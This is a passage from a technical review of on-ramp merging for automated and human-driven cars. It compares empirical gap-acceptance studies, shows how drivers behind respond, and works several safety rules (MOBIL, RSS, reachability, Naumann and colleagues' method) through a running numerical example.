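Wu and colleagues first simulated a leader that brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds and then recovers. They then used a single recorded lane change from NGSIM. Finally, they took two cases from TGSIM, a newer dataset of traffic on Interstate 90/94. The merging car in both cases was a Level 2 automated vehicle, which a human must supervise throughout. For these cases, they replayed the leader's recorded path and simulated the follower.

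| Test | Who controls the merging car | γ | Lane-change time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated braking | driver alone | 1.59 | 7.5 s |
| Simulated braking | driver with nominal controller | 0.86 | 4.6 s |
| NGSIM lane change | driver alone | 2.28 | 6.2 s |
| NGSIM lane change | driver with minimal intervention | 2.02 | 5.1 s |
| TGSIM, starting nearer the follower | Level 2 system | 0.86 | 7.2 s |
| TGSIM, starting nearer the follower | driver with minimal intervention | 0.93 | 5.9 s |
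| TGSIM, starting nearer the leader | Level 2 system | 0.65 | 9.3 s |
| TGSIM, starting nearer the leader | driver with minimal intervention | 0.94 | 6.3 s |

In the 100 runs behind the first pair of rows, the ratio never fell below 1.41 for the driver alone and never rose above 0.87 with the nominal controller. The simulated driver ignores the lag gap, so adding the computer brings in information about the follower, but it also brings a faster, better-tuned response to the leader. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the difference comes from each.

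The simulated follower also yields more readily than real drivers do. It starts to follow the merging car as soon as that car is ahead of it along the road, even if the merging car is still in its original lane. In *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used drone video from a busy merging section in Nanjing and found that at least one new follower did not yield in 28.6% of ordinary mandatory lane changes.

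The lane-change times also need careful interpretation. In the NGSIM-based tests, Wu and colleagues count the change as complete once the lag gap exceeds 8.8 m, the lead gap exceeds 7.3 m and neither pair of vehicles is within one second of collision. These thresholds come from slow traffic, with simulated speeds often around 6 m/s, and would be far too lenient in the running example. A follower 12 m behind and closing at 11 m/s passes the test, yet after a one-second reaction time its driver would have only one metre left to eliminate the 11 m/s speed difference.

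In the recorded NGSIM lane change, the disturbance roughly doubled with or without assistance. Assistance modestly improved this one event, with the car completing the change about a second earlier and the follower's typical acceleration falling from 0.58 to 0.53 m/s².

In both TGSIM cases, the Level 2 car passed on less of the disturbance than the shared controller did, although Wu and colleagues describe it as mainly tracking the leader, without explicitly coordinating its gap to the follower. These cases fit least well with the expectation that a leader-tracking system disturbs the follower more. However, the Level 2 car took longer to be ready to merge. When the merging car started near the follower, the shared controller accelerated early to open the lag gap and was ready 1.3 seconds sooner. When the merging car started near the leader, the shared controller slowed early and was ready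 three seconds sooner. At 22 m/s, a car covers 66 m of acceleration lane in three seconds, so a smoother but slower approach could leave it short of road. Two cases are too few to show how general this is, and the two systems differ in much more than their treatment of the follower.

The weight β controls how much authority the driver keeps. The computer supplies about 76% of the combined control effort under the nominal controller, about 75% at a β of 0.5, and below 43% at a β of 5. At a β of 1, stability is slightly better than under the nominal controller, with a measured ratio of about 0.80, and the follower's ride is smoother. These gains fade as β rises further, and at a β of 5 the ratio is worse than the nominal one. Average lane-change time increases with β, from 5.6 seconds at a β of 1 to 6.7 seconds at a β of 4, and at very high values the car may not complete the change within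 the 20-second simulation.

Wu and colleagues favour values of 2 to 3, and suggest higher values for cautious drivers or dense traffic so that the computer intervenes less. The advice for dense traffic is debatable, because a disturbance there can spread through more cars.

*Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of CACC* (2024) examines a line of cars under cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), in which vehicles exchange data by radio. The line is string stable, meaning that variations in the gaps shrink from car to car, only while the human share of control stays below 32.7%. The variations shrink at a 20% share and grow above 40%. The threshold applies to one controller in steady following and does not carry over to merging, but the result confirms that giving the driver more control can make things worse for the drivers behind.

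### Tests with and without the vehicle behind

The most direct experiment would run the same merging controller with and without its rear inputs and compare how hard the follower has to brake, but published tests of this kind appear to be rare. Gao and colleagues ran a comparable test for the leader. They adapted openpilot for a simulated driving competition, then removed the rule that limits speed according to the lead-vehicle estimate. The number of scenes that ended in an at-fault front collision rose from 15 to 76 out of 433.

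The clearest comparison of systems with and without data on the vehicle behind comes from car-following. In *Information Flow Topology in Mixed Traffic*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) modelled a single lane shared by human drivers and connected automated cars. They compared a looking-ahead design, in which each automated car used data from several vehicles ahead, with a looking-behind design, in which it used data from the vehicle immediately ahead and several behind. With groups of up to four vehicles, the looking-ahead design needed 40% of cars to be automated before traffic became string stable, while the looking-behind design needed 30%. With groups of six or eight, the looking-behind design needed only 20%, still less than the looking-ahead design.

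Li and colleagues then simulated 100 vehicles, with the first slowing from 15 to 12 m/s and recovering. With 20% of the vehicles automated and groups of up to six, only the looking-behind design kept the disturbance from growing. They showed this advantage only in a setting where no car changes lanes, and they left human reaction time and communication delay to future work.

*Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) also reports that adding feedback from just one following vehicle considerably enlarged the range of controller settings that gave string stability. This would give engineers more freedom in tuning the response to the vehicles ahead.

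The T-junction study by Puphal and colleagues is still the closest comparison among merging planners. It compares a planner with a weak check on the follower to one with a better check, but it does not include a planner with no check.

Research on predicting lane changes offers less direct evidence. *LC-LLM* (2024) uses a language model to forecast a vehicle's path. Adding map data, surrounding vehicles and step-by-step reasoning to information about the vehicle itself reduced the forecast error along the road by 29.6%. But the test added all the surrounding vehicles at once, so the follower's contribution is unknown. Chen and colleagues come closer to isolating the follower's role by training their model to predict whether the new follower will yield. Their model's position errors were more than 10% lower than those of existing models in lane changes around crashed vehicles. A better forecast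 of the lane changer's path is useful to a planner, but it does not show that the planner would choose a safer gap.

Modelling the driver behind does not guarantee considerate driving either. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, simulated merging cars that all predicted how a human driver behind would respond. The "selfish" version optimised only its own objective, and it cut in with a small gap because it predicted that the human would brake. The "courteous" version added a penalty for how much worse off it made the human. As the penalty increased, the car left a larger gap and the human braked less, until the human could keep a steady speed. When the human started slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind, while the selfish car accelerated and cut in.

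## How do human drivers choose gaps, and how do the drivers behind respond?

Every merging planner relies on assumptions about which gaps a human driver would take and whether the driver behind would make room. Researchers check these assumptions by recording traffic on real ramps from drones, masts or the roadside, and by putting people in driving simulators.

Many drivers merge with no vehicle close behind them in the target lane. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map*, examined about 3,900 merges at four German ramps in exiD, a public dataset of vehicle paths. Only 45% of the merging vehicles had another vehicle within 100 m behind them in the target lane, and 64% had one within 200 m. A planner that ignored vehicles behind it could complete many of these merges without harming anyone, so this flaw might go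 unnoticed in ordinary use.

When there is a follower, the distance that drivers accept depends heavily on how fast the traffic is moving. *Understanding the merging behavior patterns and evolutionary mechanism at freeway on-ramps* (2021) reports on merging traffic that averaged 2.5 m/s. The lead gap averaged about 6 m and the lag gap 15 m, though a few very long gaps raise the lag average. In *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) found gaps of about 5 to 7 m at a congested Chinese ramp when the merging car was halfway across the line. The follower in the running example, travelling at 33 m/s, would cover 7 m in 0.2 seconds.

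### The governing gap

A merging driver has to consider the gaps to both the leader and the follower, but often only one is a problem. The master's thesis *Driver mandatory lane change behavior* (Kandada, 2012) used the NGSIM recordings to plot the paths of cars changing lanes on Interstate 80 in California. Each driver interacted closely with either the leader or the follower, and Kandada calls the gap to that vehicle the governing gap. The driver adjusts speed until the governing gap is large enough, giving up part of the other gap to do so.

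In the running example, the lag gap limits the merge because the lead gap is long and growing. The merging driver could widen the lag gap by going faster than 33 m/s, but that would use up some of the 60 m in front. The driver could also slow down, let the follower pass and enter behind it. The follower would then become the leader, and the lead gap would limit the merge.

This idea explains why a driver may turn down a long lag gap when the lead gap is too small, then accept a shorter lag gap a few seconds later once the lead gap is large enough. Earlier studies had classed such drivers as inconsistent and left them out.

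Kandada sorted the lane changes into four manoeuvres. The table covers drivers moving from the ramp side onto the motorway, and the last two columns give estimates of the average critical gap.

| Manoeuvre | Governing gap | Lane changes, congested | Lane changes, free-flowing | Critical gap, congested | Critical gap, free-flowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows to enter behind a car that was further back | lead | 46 | 60 | 0.96 s | 0.83 s |
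| Speeds up to enter in front of a car that was further ahead | lag | 21 | 15 | 0.99 s | 0.85 s |
| Slows to fit between the same two cars | lead | 13 | 50 | 1.04 s | 1.07 s |
| Speeds up to fit between the same two cars | lag | 15 | 29 | 1.02 s | 1.00 s |

The lead gap was the deciding gap more often in both kinds of traffic. The critical gaps are all close to one second, partly because of how Kandada selected the data. Kandada kept only cars with both neighbours within five seconds and 76 m, which excluded drivers who waited for a very large gap, and also excluded drivers who merged almost immediately.

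### Estimating a threshold that nobody can see

Kandada estimated the critical gaps in the table using maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method that finds the distribution of critical gaps that makes the observed choices most probable.

Suppose a driver refuses a gap of 0.8 s and then accepts one of 1.2 s. The probability that this driver's critical gap lies between the two is F(1.2) − F(0.8), where F(x) is the share of drivers whose critical gap is shorter than x. If critical gaps follow the skewed lognormal distribution that Kandada used, with a mean of 1 s and a standard deviation of 0.25 s, the probability is about 59%. With a mean of 2 s and a standard deviation of 0.5 s, it is under 3%, so the first distribution fits this driver far better. The method multiplies these probabilities for all drivers and finds the distribution that makes the product as large as possible.

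The calculation needs one refused gap per driver, and the choice of gap affects the result. Kandada used the largest refused gap that was smaller than the accepted one, reasoning that a driver may pass up a larger gap before seriously trying to change lanes. This is plausible, but it also discards any evidence that the driver was inconsistent. The finding that drivers are consistent about their governing gap is therefore partly a result of the method.

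In *Merging behaviour*, Marczak, Daamen and Buisson (2013) compared accepted and rejected gaps at two motorway sites and concluded that gap acceptance models do not account for how often drivers reject a gap. Instead of a fixed threshold, they used logistic regression, which gives the probability that a driver accepts a gap.

### Closing speed, traffic and the end of the ramp

Kandada estimated that the critical gap in congested traffic was about 1.0 s when the merging car's speed was within 3 m/s of its neighbour's. The estimate rose to between 1.2 and 1.4 s when the difference was 3 to 6 m/s, though only 17 drivers were in that range. In free-flowing traffic, the speed difference had little effect. Kandada suggests this is because the difference was small compared with the traffic's overall speed.

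These estimates offer little support for entering the gap in the running example. The 1.2 s gap is longer than every critical gap in the table, so a planner using these drivers' thresholds would accept it. But in congested traffic, most of the drivers for whom the lag gap was the deciding one were already going faster than the follower when they entered. The merging car in the example is 11 m/s slower than the follower, a speed difference outside the range Kandada observed.

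Drivers also have to judge closing speed by eye. *Driver Behavior Model of Merging*, an older model tested on 102 merges, proposes that they rely on angular velocity, meaning how quickly the approaching vehicle's position or size changes in their view. The image of a vehicle approaching from directly behind grows at roughly the vehicle's width times the closing speed, divided by the square of the distance. In the running example, the rate for a follower 1.8 m wide is 1.8 × 11 ÷ 40², or about 0.7 degrees per second. At 20 m, the rate would be four times as high. This cue combines distance and closing speed, but like TTC it fails when the speeds match.

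The length of ramp remaining also affects which gaps drivers accept, depending on the traffic. In congested conditions, the drivers Kandada studied accepted shorter gaps as they neared the end of the section where they could change lanes. In free-flowing traffic, the accepted gaps stayed about the same along the section, presumably because an adequate gap was never far away. Liao and Machemehl, in *Modeling driver behavior during merge maneuvers*, found no significant relationship between merging behaviour and any one traffic variable, so it seems that no single measurement determines the decision.

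### Merging or waiting

Gu, Su and colleagues (2023) recorded more than 2,000 merging vehicles using a radar and a high-resolution camera mounted on the guardrail at a motorway merge. In *A novel merging strategy model considering the remaining distance*, they found that the follower in the target lane was the main factor affecting what the merging vehicle did.

They then trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to tell "merge" events from "wait" events. One input is RD, the remaining distance in the acceleration lane. With a decision time window of 0.6 s, the model correctly identified 97.2% of merge events and 89.4% of wait events, or 94.9% overall. Without RD, the overall accuracy was 3.9% lower, so most of the model's accuracy came from its other inputs.

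The overall accuracy makes the model look somewhat better than it is. About 70% of the events must have been merges for the three percentages to be consistent, so a model that always predicted "merge" would be right about 70% of the time. The errors on wait events matter more for safety. The model predicted "merge" in roughly one in nine cases where the human driver waited. A planner that copied the model would enter gaps that people had declined, although some may have been safe.

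The importance of the follower seems to conflict with Kandada's finding that the lead gap governs more often. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study classifies the same manoeuvre. In Kandada's data, drivers most often slowed down, let a car behind them pass, and merged after it. That car was the leader by the time of the lane change, so Kandada counted the lead gap as governing. In a study that compares waiting with merging, the same driver would count as waiting for a follower to pass.

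In the German recordings, drivers also merged later and took longer when there was a vehicle behind them. With no vehicle within 100 m behind, they used 36 to 38% of the acceleration lane on average and took about 3.4 seconds to merge. With one behind, they usually used 46 to 50% and took about 4.3 seconds. Having a leader made little difference in either case. Heavier traffic could explain part of the difference, since followers are more common when the road is busy. Li and colleagues also found large differences between ramps and warn against pooling their data, so the averages are only a rough guide.

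### What the driver behind does

A follower can change lanes or slow down to make room, or it can refuse and drive past. Followers rarely change lanes. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* (Holley, D'sa and colleagues, 2024) combined the German exiD data with HOMER, a set of roadside laser recordings from eight American ramps. Of the 4,113 followers selected, all of whom had a passing lane available and spent more than five seconds within 60 m of a merging vehicle, only 3.3% changed lanes, with 2.3% doing so in the American data and 7.8% in the German data. This count omits drivers who moved over before coming within 60 m, but a planner should not expect a follower already as close as the one in the running example to leave the lane.

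The follower therefore responds mostly by changing speed. At the congested Chinese ramp, Wang and colleagues sorted 1,077 merges by what happened after the merging car's front wheel crossed the line. In 789 (73%), which they call "courteous", the vehicle behind let the car in. In the other 288, which they call "rude", a vehicle that had been behind drove past, and the merging car entered after it. Followers who let a car in slowed only slightly. Even in the "rude" merges, the next vehicle back kept slowing to open a gap.

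The share of drivers who went past is close to the 28.6% of new followers in Nanjing who did not yield. It was lower on the German ramps, where a vehicle from behind overtook the merging car in fewer than 5% of merges. But most merging drivers there had no close follower to begin with. Among merges with a vehicle close behind at some stage, the share was about one in ten. These overtakes were tight, with an average time to collision under two seconds at three of the four sites when no other vehicle was close behind the overtaking one.

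At the Chinese site, the merging car also travelled farther while crossing the line when another vehicle forced its way past (27.5 m) than when the follower gave way (18.4 m). The forced cases occurred more often near the end of the lane. Wang and colleagues suggest that merging drivers push harder there, which may provoke the drivers beside them. An equally simple explanation is that drivers end up near the end of the lane because others keep refusing to let them in.

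Recordings show drivers' actions but not their intentions. A follower who slows may be making room, or may only be reacting to brake lights further ahead. One who drives past may not have noticed the merging car. Yielding also makes critical gaps harder to estimate, because a driver may enter a gap that was too small until the follower widened it. *Modeling Gap Acceptance at Freeway Merges* (Lee, 2006) accounts for this by including normal, forced and cooperative merges in a single critical-gap function.

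### When both drivers decide at once

In an experiment, researchers can fix the starting positions and record how each driver uses the pedals. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) put nine pairs of people in a shared simulation at TU Delft. Each person saw a top-down view of two lanes joining into one and controlled one car's accelerator and brake, while the computer steered. The two drivers could not see or hear each other, and neither had right of way. They were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision.

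In every run, the cars emerged from a tunnel 50 m before the merge point, on course to collide if neither driver reacted. Siebinga and colleagues used 11 combinations of position and speed, and each pair of drivers drove each combination ten times, for 110 merges per pair. Only 28 of the 990 runs ended in a collision.

The starting conditions largely determined who went first. In five of the 11 combinations, the same side went first in every run without a collision, whichever pair was driving. A regression fitted to all the results gives the odds that the left driver goes first:

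log-odds = −0.32 + 1.15 × headway advantage − 3.41 × speed advantage

The left car's headway advantage is how many metres ahead it would be at the merge point if both cars kept their speed. With no headway advantage and equal speeds, the left driver goes first 42% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. With a 4 m headway advantage and equal speeds, the left driver goes first 99% of the time. If the left car is also 0.8 m/s faster, this falls to 82%. Higher speed makes a driver less likely to go first because a faster car with the same headway advantage starts further back.

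A clear headway advantage also shortened the conflict. With equal speeds and no advantage, the cars took about 1.6 seconds to get off their collision course. According to the regression, a 4 m advantage for the driver who went first cut this to about 0.6 seconds.

In most runs both drivers acted as soon as they gained control, and usually one accelerated while the other slowed down. They had apparently worked out who would go first while still in the tunnel. They then held the pedal steady until something prompted a new decision. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers look for a plan that is good enough and keep to it until it stops working. This conflicts with the many driver models in which people continuously optimise their acceleration.

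The experiment also raises a problem for planners in which the merging car moves first and the follower then reacts, because there was often no first mover. Such a planner could treat the follower's slowing down as a response to its own manoeuvre when the follower had already decided to yield. It could also start to merge in front of a driver who had already decided to go first and was committed to that plan for the next second or so.

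The results also cast doubt on the labels "rude" and "courteous". Siebinga and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues could not control where the vehicles started, so a driver who went past may simply have been in a better position to do so. This is encouraging for a planner, which can measure position and speed but not a driver's character.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to motorways. The participants averaged 25 years old, and each faced the same opponent 110 times, so they may have learned each other's habits. The top-down view made speeds easy to judge. Traffic already on a British motorway has priority, which could make drivers behind less willing to give way to a car that is slightly ahead.

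### The view from the follower's seat

The merging car's behaviour before it crosses the line can also affect the follower. In *Would You Trust a Vehicle Merging into Your Lane?*, Goto and Eder (2023) had 25 licensed drivers follow a car in virtual reality at 4.4 m/s (about 16 km/h) with a 10 m gap. An automated car in the next lane matched its speed to the traffic, indicated and waited for room. The participants could let it in or refuse, and afterwards rated its behaviour from 0 to 10.

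The merging car began alongside the gap, either near the participant's car, in the middle, or near the leader. Participants refused to let it in significantly more often when it was near them than when it was near the leader, but its position made no significant difference to their average trust.

When the car started near the leader, it had to drop back to open a safe lead gap. Participants rated it more cooperative and trustworthy when it braked at 0.5 m/s² than at 2 m/s². The higher rate is the "comfortable" braking in the IDM example, so braking that is acceptable to the merging car's passengers may still bother the driver behind.

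Even when the car braked gently, trust was significantly lower if it waited three seconds after indicating than if it waited one. Shortening the merging section from 200 m to 100 m made no significant difference to the ratings of hard braking, although Goto and Eder had expected people to tolerate harder braking when the lane was about to end. The shorter section did lower trust in the car that braked gently, because that approach took longer. Goto and Eder recommend that on a short ramp the car start in the middle of the gap, where it does not need to drop back, and merge as soon as there is room.

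Most participants had learned to drive in the United Kingdom, and they knew that a collision could not hurt them. At 16 km/h they also had time to watch the merging car and decide. The follower in the running example has 3.6 seconds before contact, so a merging car that indicated and then waited three seconds would use up nearly all of that time.

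## How large must the gap behind be?

Drivers who merged after an interaction with one neighbour in the NGSIM recordings accepted gaps of about a second, but an engineer can't infer from their choices how large the gap behind must be for a safe merge. Researchers have proposed several rules for calculating the required gap from the two cars' speeds. With the merging car at 22 m/s and the follower at 33 m/s, the main rules require a lag gap of 95 to 166 m, so all of them reject the 40 m gap in the running example. The required gaps differ because the rules are based on different assumptions about how late the follower reacts, how hard it brakes, and what the merging car does next.

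### MOBIL: how hard would the follower brake?

MOBIL, the lane-changing rule from the developers of the IDM, is short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes". Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, set out its two tests, which both use accelerations from a car-following model. The first is the safety criterion:

follower's acceleration after the lane change ≥ −b_safe

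The gap must be large enough that the new follower does not have to brake harder than a fixed limit. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, put the limit at about 4 m/s².

To apply the test, the planner puts the follower's figures into the IDM, with the merging car as the vehicle ahead. The follower already drives at its desired speed of 33 m/s, so the speed term is one and cancels the free acceleration. This leaves braking of 1.4 × (D/s)² m/s², where s is the lag gap and D the desired gap. D is the sum of 2 m for the minimum gap, 49.5 m for the time gap of 1.5 s, and 108.5 m for the closing speed of 11 m/s, which comes to 160 m. The braking stays within 4 m/s² if s is at least 160 ÷ √(4 ÷ 1.4), or 94.6 m. At 40 m, the modelled follower would brake at 22 m/s², which no car can do.

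The result depends heavily on the inputs. The timid and aggressive drivers in the table have the parameter values Kesting and colleagues suggest, except for desired speed, which stays at 33 m/s.

| Change to the calculation | Lag gap required |
|---|---|
| None | 95 m |
| Braking limit of 2 m/s² | 134 m |
| Braking limit of 8 m/s² | 67 m |
| Timid follower | 122 m |
| Aggressive follower | 76 m |
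| Merging car at 28 m/s | 60 m |
| Merging car at 33 m/s | 31 m |

The merging car's own speed has the largest effect. The test would accept a 40 m gap only if the car reached about 31.4 m/s. Treiber and Kesting consider gap-acceptance rules insufficient if they ignore the speed difference, and these figures support that view.

The choice of car-following model matters even more than its parameters. At 95 m, steady braking of about 0.6 m/s² would avoid contact, but the modelled driver brakes at 4 m/s², largely to regain a normal following distance. The corrected version for adaptive cruise control avoids this overreaction to cut-ins. It brakes at roughly the rate needed to avoid contact plus, at most, the comfortable rate. At 40 m, these rates are 1.5 and 2 m/s², and a 1% share of the original model's braking brings the total to about 3.7 m/s². This is below the limit, so MOBIL would accept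 the gap in the running example. At equal speeds, it would accept a gap of about 4 m. A more realistic model of a calm driver therefore makes the safety test much weaker, unless the engineer also lowers the limit.

The second test, the incentive criterion, checks whether the lane change is worth making:

own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

Each gain is the driver's acceleration after the lane change minus the acceleration before it. The old follower is the car behind in the lane that the merging car leaves. The politeness factor p, typically between 0 and 0.5, sets how much weight the other drivers' gains get. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes the range of p as running from purely egoistic to more cooperative driving. Treiber and Kesting note that most other lane-changing models correspond to a p of zero.

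Suppose the merging car has 100 m of ramp left and no car behind it on the ramp. By entering, it would go from braking at 3.4 m/s² to accelerating at 1.1 m/s², a gain of 4.5 m/s². The new follower would lose about 22 m/s². With a politeness weight p of zero, the lane change easily passes a threshold of 0.2 m/s². With a p of 0.2, the total is 4.5 − 4.4, or 0.1 m/s², and the lane change just fails. But with 80 m of ramp left, the merging car's own gain rises to 7.1 m/s², and the lane change passes even with a p of 0.2. The merging car's gain can therefore outweigh politeness as the ramp runs out. The safety criterion does not change, so the follower's protection depends on it.

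Kesting and colleagues point out that MOBIL rules out crashes caused by lane changes as long as the car-following model itself is crash-free. This guarantee applies to simulated drivers, who react instantly, and MOBIL checks safety only at the moment of the decision. At equal speeds it accepts a lag gap of 31 m, but the follower would need 33 m to avoid a crash if the merging car then made an emergency stop and the follower braked just as hard after a one-second delay.

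### RSS: what if the merging car has to stop?

Mobileye's formal model, with its rule against reckless cut-ins, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the safe distance by a worse case than MOBIL's. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can until it stops. The driver behind accelerates throughout the response time and only then brakes, at a moderate rate. The distance is safe if the cars still do not touch:

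safe distance = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² ÷ (2b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2b_max)

Here v_r is the rear car's speed, v_f is the front car's speed, ρ (rho) is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_max. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

The running example uses a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² by the follower and 8 m/s² by the merging car.

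| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's travel at its initial speed during the response time | 33 × 1 | 33 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½ × 3 × 1² | 1.5 m |
| Follower's braking distance, now from 36 m/s | 36² ÷ (2 × 4) | 162 m |
| Merging car's braking distance, subtracted | 22² ÷ (2 × 8) | −30.25 m |
| Safe distance | | 166.25 m |

This compares where the two cars stop, but they must not touch before then either. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, goes through the possible cases. The rear car may start out slower, but because the front car brakes harder, once the rear car is the faster of the two it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so checking those two moments is enough.

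Almost all of the 166 m comes from the follower's braking distance, so b_min matters most. If the follower brakes at 7 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance falls to 97 m. Hasuo quotes values with a response time of 0.3 s and acceleration of 2 m/s², which give 121 m, but a response that short suits an automated car better than a human driver. Matching the follower's speed helps less than it does under MOBIL. A car merging at 33 m/s would still need 128 m, a time gap of 3.9 s, which is nearly twice what the Highway Code advises. If the merging car could commit to never braking harder than 4 m/s², it would need 136 m instead of 166 m, but it could make that commitment only with plenty of room in front.

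RSS also specifies which driver has to act. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when two cars are too close both along the road and sideways. The required response depends on which of these distances became unsafe last. If the merging car moves over with the follower 40 m behind, the distance along the road is already unsafe, so the sideways movement creates the danger and the merging car must stop moving across. If it enters 170 m ahead at 22 m/s, the distance along the road is safe at first but falls below the required 166 m about a third of a second later, so the follower must respond.

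Hasuo stresses that the proof behind the RSS guarantee assumes other road users follow the same principles, and that it is unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents. A car that follows the rules can still be in a crash, but it will not be responsible for it.

### Reachability: every motion the follower could make

RSS starts from the distance at one moment, but a lane change takes several seconds, and the follower may move in many ways in that time. Reachability analysis covers all of them by computing every position a vehicle could occupy at each future moment, given limits on its speed, acceleration and braking. If the merging car's plan never overlaps with those positions, no motion within the limits can cause a collision.

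Pek, Zahn and Althoff (2017), in *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles*, applied this idea to lane changes. They define a safe free space in each lane, which begins a safe distance ahead of the follower and ends a safe distance behind the leader. Only braking by the leader or acceleration by the follower can shrink this space, so their method doesn't have to test each motion separately. The merging car must stay inside the safe free space of every lane it occupies.

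The gaps are large because Pek and colleagues assume the worst case for how the driver behind reacts. They found no rule on when or how a driver must react to a vehicle merging in front, so they assume the driver accelerates fully until the merging car has completed the lane change, and only then reacts. Even after that, the follower must have room to stop if the merging car makes an emergency stop.

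In the running example, suppose the lane change takes four seconds and the follower may speed up to 36 m/s. Pek and colleagues limit acceleration according to engine power, which allows the follower only about 1.2 m/s² at this speed. It covers 140 m in the four seconds while the merging car covers 88 m, so the gap shrinks by 52 m. With a reaction time of 1 s and braking of 8 m/s² for both cars, the follower then needs another 87 m. The lag gap at the start must therefore be about 139 m. Engineers can assume gentler acceleration by changing a parameter in the method, but even if the follower held 33 m/s, the merging car would still need a gap of 115 m.

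Pek and colleagues tested 556 lane changes by human drivers between the main lanes of US Highway 101, using NGSIM recordings from one morning. With a reaction time of zero, an average of 56.7% passed. This fell to 54.9% at 0.3 s, the value they used for automated cars, and to 39.8% at 1 s, the value they used for humans. Lane changes failed mainly because the car was too close to the follower, or because the gap would have vanished if the follower had accelerated fully.

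These drivers all completed their lane changes, so failing the test does not mean there was a near miss. When Pek and colleagues simulated emergency braking, every lane change that failed the test ended in a collision and none that passed did. The test therefore correctly identifies which lane changes could end in a collision under its assumptions, but it does not estimate how likely a collision is. Most human drivers apparently accept that risk several times on an ordinary trip.

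### Touching the line and waiting

Naumann, Königshof and Stiller (2019), in *Provably Safe and Smooth Lane Changes in Mixed Traffic*, object that the gaps Pek and colleagues require do not occur in dense traffic. Their alternative keeps the RSS safe distance but gives the follower a chance to react before the merging car commits to the lane change. By their definition, a cut-in is not reckless towards the follower if the merging car signals, starts with at least the safe distance behind it, and slowly moves across the edge of the target lane, and the follower then keeps a safe distance for a set response time (they use 2 s).

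The merging car proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a gap and adjusts its speed in its own lane until it is alongside a suitable position, keeping a safe distance from the car ahead in that lane.
2. It signals.
3. If the gap is so large that even a fully accelerating follower would leave a safe distance, it changes lanes at once. This is the test of Pek and colleagues, and Naumann and colleagues expect it to fail in normal traffic.
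4. Otherwise, it checks whether the distances to both the leader and the follower are safe now, and whether they will remain safe until the end of the wait if the follower holds its speed. If so, it moves just over the line and waits for 2 s.
5. If the follower has kept a safe distance, the car completes the lane change. If not, it returns to its own lane.

When the check in the fourth step fails, the merging car needs what Naumann and colleagues call courtesy. It stays in its lane with the indicator on and uses the corrected IDM to predict how the follower would drive if it were already behind the merging car. The merging car can start to cross the line only after the follower has opened the gap. If that doesn't happen within a time limit, the merging car looks for another gap.

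The method is less demanding because the car can abandon the attempt until the end of the wait. To keep that option, it stays mostly within its old lane, where the driver behind it must still keep a safe distance. The car also positions itself close to the leader. Its assumed response time is 0.1 s, so it needs little space in front, which leaves more for the human driver behind.

Naumann and colleagues assume that the follower has a response time of 1 s, accelerates at 3 m/s² and brakes at 7 m/s² or more, and that the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². In the running example, these values give a safe distance of 97 m, but the distance must still be safe at the end of the wait. If the merging car takes one second to reach the line and waits for two seconds, a follower that holds its speed gains 33 m, so the lag gap has to be about 130 m at the start. This is only about 9 m less than the 139 m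 from the reachability calculation.

The method shortens the required gap much more in slow traffic. When all the cars drive at 10 m/s, it requires a lag gap of about 17 m. With the top speed of 16.7 m/s from their evaluation, Pek and colleagues' test requires about 47 m, because a car at 10 m/s can still accelerate strongly. Naumann and colleagues focused mainly on city streets, where lane changes are often mandatory.

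Their evaluation is thin. They implemented the method in a simulator and ran it on one street in Karlsruhe, where the car merged when the follower cooperated and gave up after some time when it didn't. They provided a video but no statistics, reasoning that success depends on whether the follower cooperates and that safety follows from the proof. The proof does support the safety claim, but it doesn't show how often the car would merge in real traffic, and making merges possible was the reason for relaxing the rule. They left using large traffic datasets to choose suitable safety parameters for future work.

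Abandoning a merge is also harder on a motorway ramp. At 22 m/s, a car uses 44 m of the acceleration lane during a two-second wait, and it then needs about another 80 m to stop if it has to return to that lane. A car that tries this near the end of the ramp does not have enough lane left to return and stop.

### The four rules compared

The table gives the lag gap each rule requires in the running example, and the gap it would require if the merging car had first reached the follower's speed.

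| Rule | Assumed behaviour of the follower | Merging car at 22 m/s | Merging car at 33 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBIL with the original IDM | reacts at once and brakes at no more than 4 m/s² | 95 m | 31 m |
| RSS | accelerates for 1 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² | 166 m | 128 m |
| Pek and colleagues | accelerates for 4 s, reacts after another 1 s, then brakes at 8 m/s² | 139 m | 57 m |
| Naumann and colleagues | holds its speed for 3 s, accelerates for 1 s, then brakes at 7 m/s² | 130 m | 59 m |

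RSS requires the largest gap in this table only because the follower's assumed braking is gentle. If the follower braked at 8 m/s², RSS would require 85 m in the running example, less than any other rule. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which method is most cautious in principle. Speeding up on the ramp reduces the required gap by 38 to 82 m, depending on the rule, but a 40 m gap would then be enough only under MOBIL.

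### Guaranteed safety or a chance to merge

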